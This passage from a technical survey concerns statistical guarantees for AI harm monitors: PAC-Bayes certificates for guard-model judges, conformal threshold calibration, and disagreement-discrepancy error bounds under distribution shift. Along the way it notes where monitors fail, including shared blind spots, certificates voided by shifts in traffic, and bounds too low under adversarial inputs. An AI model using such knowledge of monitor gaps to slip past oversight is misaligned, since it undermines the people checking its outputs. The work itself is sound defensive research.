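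The 95% is also an assumption, and checking it takes more labels than the developer saved. For it to hold, the harmful exchanges in the unflagged traffic must make up at most 5 per million of all traffic. Showing this requires labelling about 600,000 exchanges and finding no harmful ones. Without the check, the developer is relying on the two classifiers to miss different harmful exchanges. That is doubtful, because several monitors tended to miss the same requests in the stacking experiments described earlier.

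The developer can also label some exchanges from both groups and weight the results by group size. This removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. With equal numbers of labels from each group, one harmful exchange found in the unflagged 99% counts as much as 99 found in the flagged 1%, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the labelled unflagged exchanges happen to include one or two harmful ones.

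Synthetic attacks and prompts from hired testers are the cheapest examples to obtain. Twenty-nine of them certify the miss rate only on prompts from the same source. Applying the result to real attackers requires a separate argument that their prompts are similar.

### PAC-Bayes certificates for language-model judges

A developer can't train a monitor on the labelled cases held out to count its errors. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses the same labelled sample for training and for counting errors. Its judges are guard models, which are language models that classify a prompt and response as safe or unsafe.

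The training error of a judge is normally too optimistic, because training picked the judge that fits the sample. One can correct for this by charging for the number of judges that training could have picked. Suppose a code of $\ell$ bits describes the judge, and no code is the beginning of another. Allow each possible judge a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-\ell}$. By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so Hoeffding's inequality holds for all the judges at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

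$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ell \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R(f)$ is the error rate on the training sample. A judge with a short description has a small penalty, and it doesn't matter how training found it.

Lamb and colleagues use a tighter bound from PAC-Bayes theory, which compares what training produced with a distribution over judges fixed in advance:

$$R(f) \le \inf_{t>0} \frac{1-\exp\!\big(-t\hat R(f) - C/n\big)}{1-e^{-t}}, \qquad C = \ell\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}.$$

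If the compressed file has $b$ bits, then

$$\ell = b + \lfloor\log_2 b\rfloor + 2\lfloor\log_2(\lfloor\log_2 b\rfloor+1)\rfloor + 1,$$

where the extra terms pay for recording the file's length. A file of 100 bits has $\ell = 111$. If such a judge has a training error of 15%, the bound at 95% confidence is 36% with 792 examples and 16% with 300,567.

Encoding a whole language model would take billions of bits, but the code only has to describe what training changed. The developer fixes the guard model before seeing the sample, so that model adds no bits to the code. Training then adjusts an adaptor, a small set of extra parameters, using ordinary log loss. The researchers then round the adaptor's parameters to a few bits each and losslessly compress the result.

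Their most compact adaptor, LoRA-GT, can have as few as one trained number per layer. Two-bit rounding turns each number into −1, 0 or +1 times a common scale. For a guard model with 32 layers, the numbers take 64 bits and the scale takes 16, for a total of 80 bits. An earlier version stored a separate scale for every layer, which would take 576 bits.

The researchers tested five guard models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from Qwen3Guard. The ranges below cover all five. LoRA is the standard adaptor and has far more trained parameters.

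| Benchmark | Training examples | Certified error, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, the certificates were within about two percentage points of the test error. Ordinary LoRA's certificates were vacuous in every case, including on BeaverTails. Its compressed files took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, or at least 2.7 bits per training example. A label takes only one bit, so a file of that size could store every training label, and a bound based on file length can't rule that out.

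The compact adaptors are less accurate than LoRA. Their test error is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher on BeaverTails and 16 points higher for the smaller Llama Guard model on Aegis. On Egida, some error rates roughly double, though Lamb and colleagues call the loss of accuracy generally slight.

Counting errors on held-out cases often gives a tighter bound than a PAC-Bayes certificate. The best LoRA judge on Egida, which has no useful PAC-Bayes certificate, was wrong on about 17 of the 196 test cases. Even after allowing for the choice among six LoRA configurations, the binomial bound on its error is about 15%, far below the 36% certified for the compact judges. In Lamb and colleagues' own comparison, their method was tighter than the held-out bound by up to 0.27 when very little data was held out, but the held-out bound became tighter once around 10% of the data was held out on the two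 small benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. PAC-Bayes certificates therefore seem most useful when a developer can't hold out even a tenth of a small sample, or wants to know which kinds of adaptation generalise.

The bound is calculated from the judge's mistakes on the sample and the length of its description, so it doesn't depend on whether the judge was trained with a calibrated surrogate loss. Bounding the error rate through a surrogate would give a looser result. The researchers also certify the Brier risk, the average squared error of the estimated probability. A wrong verdict has a squared error of at least one quarter, so four times the Brier risk bounds the error rate. For the smallest Qwen3Guard model on BeaverTails, this gives a bound of 52%, compared with 17.4% from the direct certificate. A certificate based on excess surrogate risk could be tighter, but it would need a lower bound on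 $R_\varphi^*$.

The certificate holds only if the sample comes from the same distribution as the deployed traffic. A change in the generator (the model whose responses the judge reads), its sampling settings, its system prompt or the mix of user prompts voids the certificate. Recomputing it for the same adaptor takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. The BeaverTails responses came from Alpaca-7B, so those certificates don't apply to a judge that monitors a current model. The Egida responses came from ten models, and their certificate applies only to the mixture of those models, not to any one of them.

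The guard model must also be independent of the sample. If a benchmark had been in a guard model's original training data, the short adaptor would no longer describe everything learned from that benchmark. Lamb and colleagues say they aren't aware of any such overlap. Similarly, when a monitor consists of a prompt, the certificate must account for the prompt if it was chosen by its results on the sample, but not if it was written before anyone saw the sample.

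### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

A developer may prefer to fix the acceptable miss rate first and then find a threshold that meets it. Conformal risk control does this with very few cases, though with a weaker guarantee. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, restate the standard method and extend it. For a monitor, take $n$ harmful cases that played no part in training, and let $L_i(t)$ be 1 if the monitor misses case $i$ at threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. Use the highest threshold for which

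$$\frac{L_1(t)+\dots+L_n(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The chance of missing the next harmful case is then at most $\alpha$. Suppose the developer also had the next case and chose the highest threshold that missed at most a share $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ cases. The chance of missing the next case would be at most $\alpha$, because each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the one that comes next. The actual rule sets the threshold without the next case and counts that case as a miss (the $+1$), so its threshold is the same or lower, and lowering a threshold never adds misses.

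With $\alpha = 10\%$, nine harmful cases are enough, compared with 29 for the binomial certificate. Fewer are needed because the 10% is an average over all the samples that the developer might have drawn. If the threshold is the lowest of nine scores, the true miss rate is above 10% for 39% of samples. A developer who calibrates once and relies on the result for months probably wants the binomial guarantee. The average guarantee suits a service that recalibrates often.

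The argument also needs a loss that never rises as the threshold falls. Misses satisfy this, but a weighted mix of misses and false alarms doesn't. For such losses, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that choosing among $m$ thresholds can push the expected loss above the target by at most

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}}$$

for losses between 0 and 1, provided that the last threshold in the search meets the target. With 100 thresholds, $D$ is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.8 for 10,000. A developer who wants an expected loss of at most 10% with 1,000 cases therefore has to aim for 4.4%. The researchers also show that for this selection rule, no bound can shrink faster than $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$ in general.

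If the calibration cases come from $P$ and the monitor runs on $Q$, the developer can multiply each loss by its density ratio, as in importance-weighted training. If the largest possible ratio is $W$, the unseen case's weighted loss could be as large as $W$, so the rule replaces $+1$ with $+W$. At $\alpha = 10\%$, the minimum number of cases rises from 9 to 99 when $W$ is 10, and to 999 when $W$ is 100.

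The main excess term in their bound also grows in proportion to $W$, so keeping it constant takes $W^2$ times as many cases. With 100 thresholds and $W = 10$, it takes 100,000 cases to reach the 5.6 points that 1,000 cases gave without a shift. The bound may be looser than necessary for misses alone, because it also covers losses that rise and fall.

These results assume that the developer knows the ratio. If the ratio is estimated, the population risk computed from it can be off by as much as the average absolute error of the weights, so an average error of 0.05 can shift the result by up to 5 percentage points. For a miss rate, the ratio must compare harmful cases in $P$ with harmful cases in $Q$, and a sample of recent traffic contains very few harmful cases from $Q$.

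Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the whole ratio. Their method learns a threshold $h(x)$ that varies with the input and adds a penalty that pulls a multiple of $h$ towards $w$. The penalty seems to require $w$, but

$$\mathbb E_P\big[(\beta h - w)^2\big] = \beta^2\,\mathbb E_P[h^2] - 2\beta\,\mathbb E_Q[h] + \text{constant},$$

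because weighting by $w$ turns an average over $P$ into an average over $Q$. The developer can estimate both averages from unlabelled inputs. The resulting thresholds have the intended coverage on $Q$ up to an error that Joshi and colleagues bound. In their experiments on crime statistics and microscope images, the method outperformed methods that estimate the ratio.

### Bounds from unlabelled traffic

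Unlabelled traffic is plentiful, and one method uses it to bound the error on $Q$ without any labels from $Q$. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the disagreement discrepancy between a monitor $f$ and another classifier $g$ as

$$\Delta(f,g) = \Pr_Q(f \ne g) - \Pr_P(f \ne g).$$

If $g$ were the true labels, this would be exactly the increase in the monitor's error from $P$ to $Q$. The labels on $Q$ are unknown, so the method looks for a $g$ that makes the increase as large as possible:

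1. Train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the monitor on inputs from $P$ and to disagree with it on inputs from $Q$. The critic is a linear function of the monitor's internal features or of its output scores.
2. Repeat with several starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out inputs.
3. Add this discrepancy to the monitor's measured error on $P$, plus a term for sampling error.

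With $n_P$ labelled cases from $P$ and $n_Q$ unlabelled ones from $Q$, the bound is

$$R_Q(f) \le \hat R_P(f) + \hat\Delta(f,g) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}}.$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the discrepancy of the true labels is no larger than that of the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. They argue for it on the grounds that the critic is trained specifically to make this monitor look bad, while the true labels were not chosen with that aim.

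The method is much less pessimistic than the domain-adaptation bound, because it measures only disagreement with this one monitor and has no $\lambda$ term. The table, which ignores sampling error, uses the earlier examples to show both the improvement and the danger. The first three rows use the population in which type D makes up 10% of $Q$, and the last uses the change in usage policy.

| Situation | True error on $Q$ | Bound |
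|---|---|---|
| Type D is harmful, and the critic can treat it separately | 28.9% | 31% |
| Type D is harmless, and the critic can treat it separately | 18.9% | 31% |
| Type D is harmful, but the critic must treat types A and D alike | 28.9% | 26% |
| The policy changes and the inputs don't | 30% | 21% |

In the first row, the domain-adaptation bound was about 60%. In the third row, the critic can't disagree about type D without also disagreeing about type A, which is more common in $P$. Its largest possible discrepancy is 5 points, less than the true increase of 7.9, so the bound is too low. In the last row, the two populations have the same inputs, so every critic has a discrepancy of zero.

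Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, with $\delta$ set to 1%. The bounds from critics that used the full features were always valid but were off by 28 percentage points on average. The bounds from critics that used only the output scores were valid in 98.9% of cases and were off by 15 points. Four earlier methods, which estimate the error without bounding it, were off by 7 to 11 points but underestimated it in at least 70% of cases.

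The assumption failed much more often with domain-adversarial methods, which train a network to produce features that look alike on $P$ and $Q$ and so leave the critic few differences to use. The bounds from output scores were valid in only 75% of those cases. A monitor's developer might well use such methods to cope with a shift, and would then have to give up this check. The argument that nobody chose the labels to defeat the classifier is also weaker for monitors, since attackers choose their inputs with the monitor in mind.

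The sampling term alone makes the method unusable for rare harms. With 10,000 cases from each population and 95% confidence, the term is 2.7 percentage points. Reducing it to one in 100,000 would take about 75 billion cases from each population.

### When the critic's own loss is inconsistent

Like the monitor, the critic needs a surrogate loss for training. A poor surrogate is dangerous because training can stop short of the largest discrepancy, which makes the bound too low and therefore too optimistic.

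Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that the loss Rosenfeld and Garg used has this fault when there are more than two classes. Even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic, minimising it can leave the discrepancy below its maximum. Consider an input whose density is $p$ in the training population and $q$ in deployment. The best critic disagrees with the monitor there whenever $p/q$ is below 1. With $K$ classes, the critic that minimises the surrogate disagrees only when $p/q$ is below

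$$\frac{K}{2K-2},$$

which is 0.75 for three classes and 0.56 for ten. Between this value and 1, the critic wrongly agrees. The loss compares the score of the monitor's class with the average score of the others, whereas the critic's verdict depends on the highest of them.

For two classes the formula gives 1 and the gap vanishes, so a monitor that only separates harmful from benign is unaffected. In this case the critic is an ordinary logistic classifier, trained to give the monitor's verdict on inputs from $P$ and the opposite verdict on inputs from $Q$. Its discrepancy is $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is its error rate on an equal mixture of the two. The square-root bound for the logistic loss therefore applies. If the critic's excess surrogate risk on the mixture is $e$, its discrepancy is at most $2\sqrt{2e}$ below the maximum. This guarantee assumes an unrestricted critic. A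 linear critic can fail in the same ways as a linear probe, and Marchant and colleagues note that nobody has a successful $H$-consistency analysis for the deep networks in use.

A monitor that sorts exchanges into several categories of harm does need the repair. Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with

$$-\ln\big(1-\sigma_y(x)\big),$$

where $\sigma_y(x)$ is the probability that the critic gives to the monitor's class. This loss penalises agreement and leaves the critic free to divide the remaining probability as it likes. Together with cross-entropy on $P$, it is consistent for any number of classes.

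The researchers repeated the earlier image experiments with both losses. The new loss yielded the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the 130 combinations of shift and model. The resulting bounds failed less often at most confidence levels, but with either loss they still failed more often than the stated rate when $\delta$ was small. A consistent loss doesn't prevent a bound from failing when the true labels have a larger discrepancy than any critic in the set.

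In another test, an attacker altered some of the deployment images, within a fixed limit, to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. This is closer to a monitor's situation than the natural shifts are. Of three competing losses, the new one found the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases without an attack and in every case when the attacker altered half the images.

The same technique can detect a harmful shift without bounding the error. A critic learns to disagree with the classifier on recent inputs, and unusually high disagreement triggers an alarm. On a heart-disease dataset with five classes, the new loss raised the alarm's AUROC from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten recent inputs, and from 0.913 to 0.984 with twenty.
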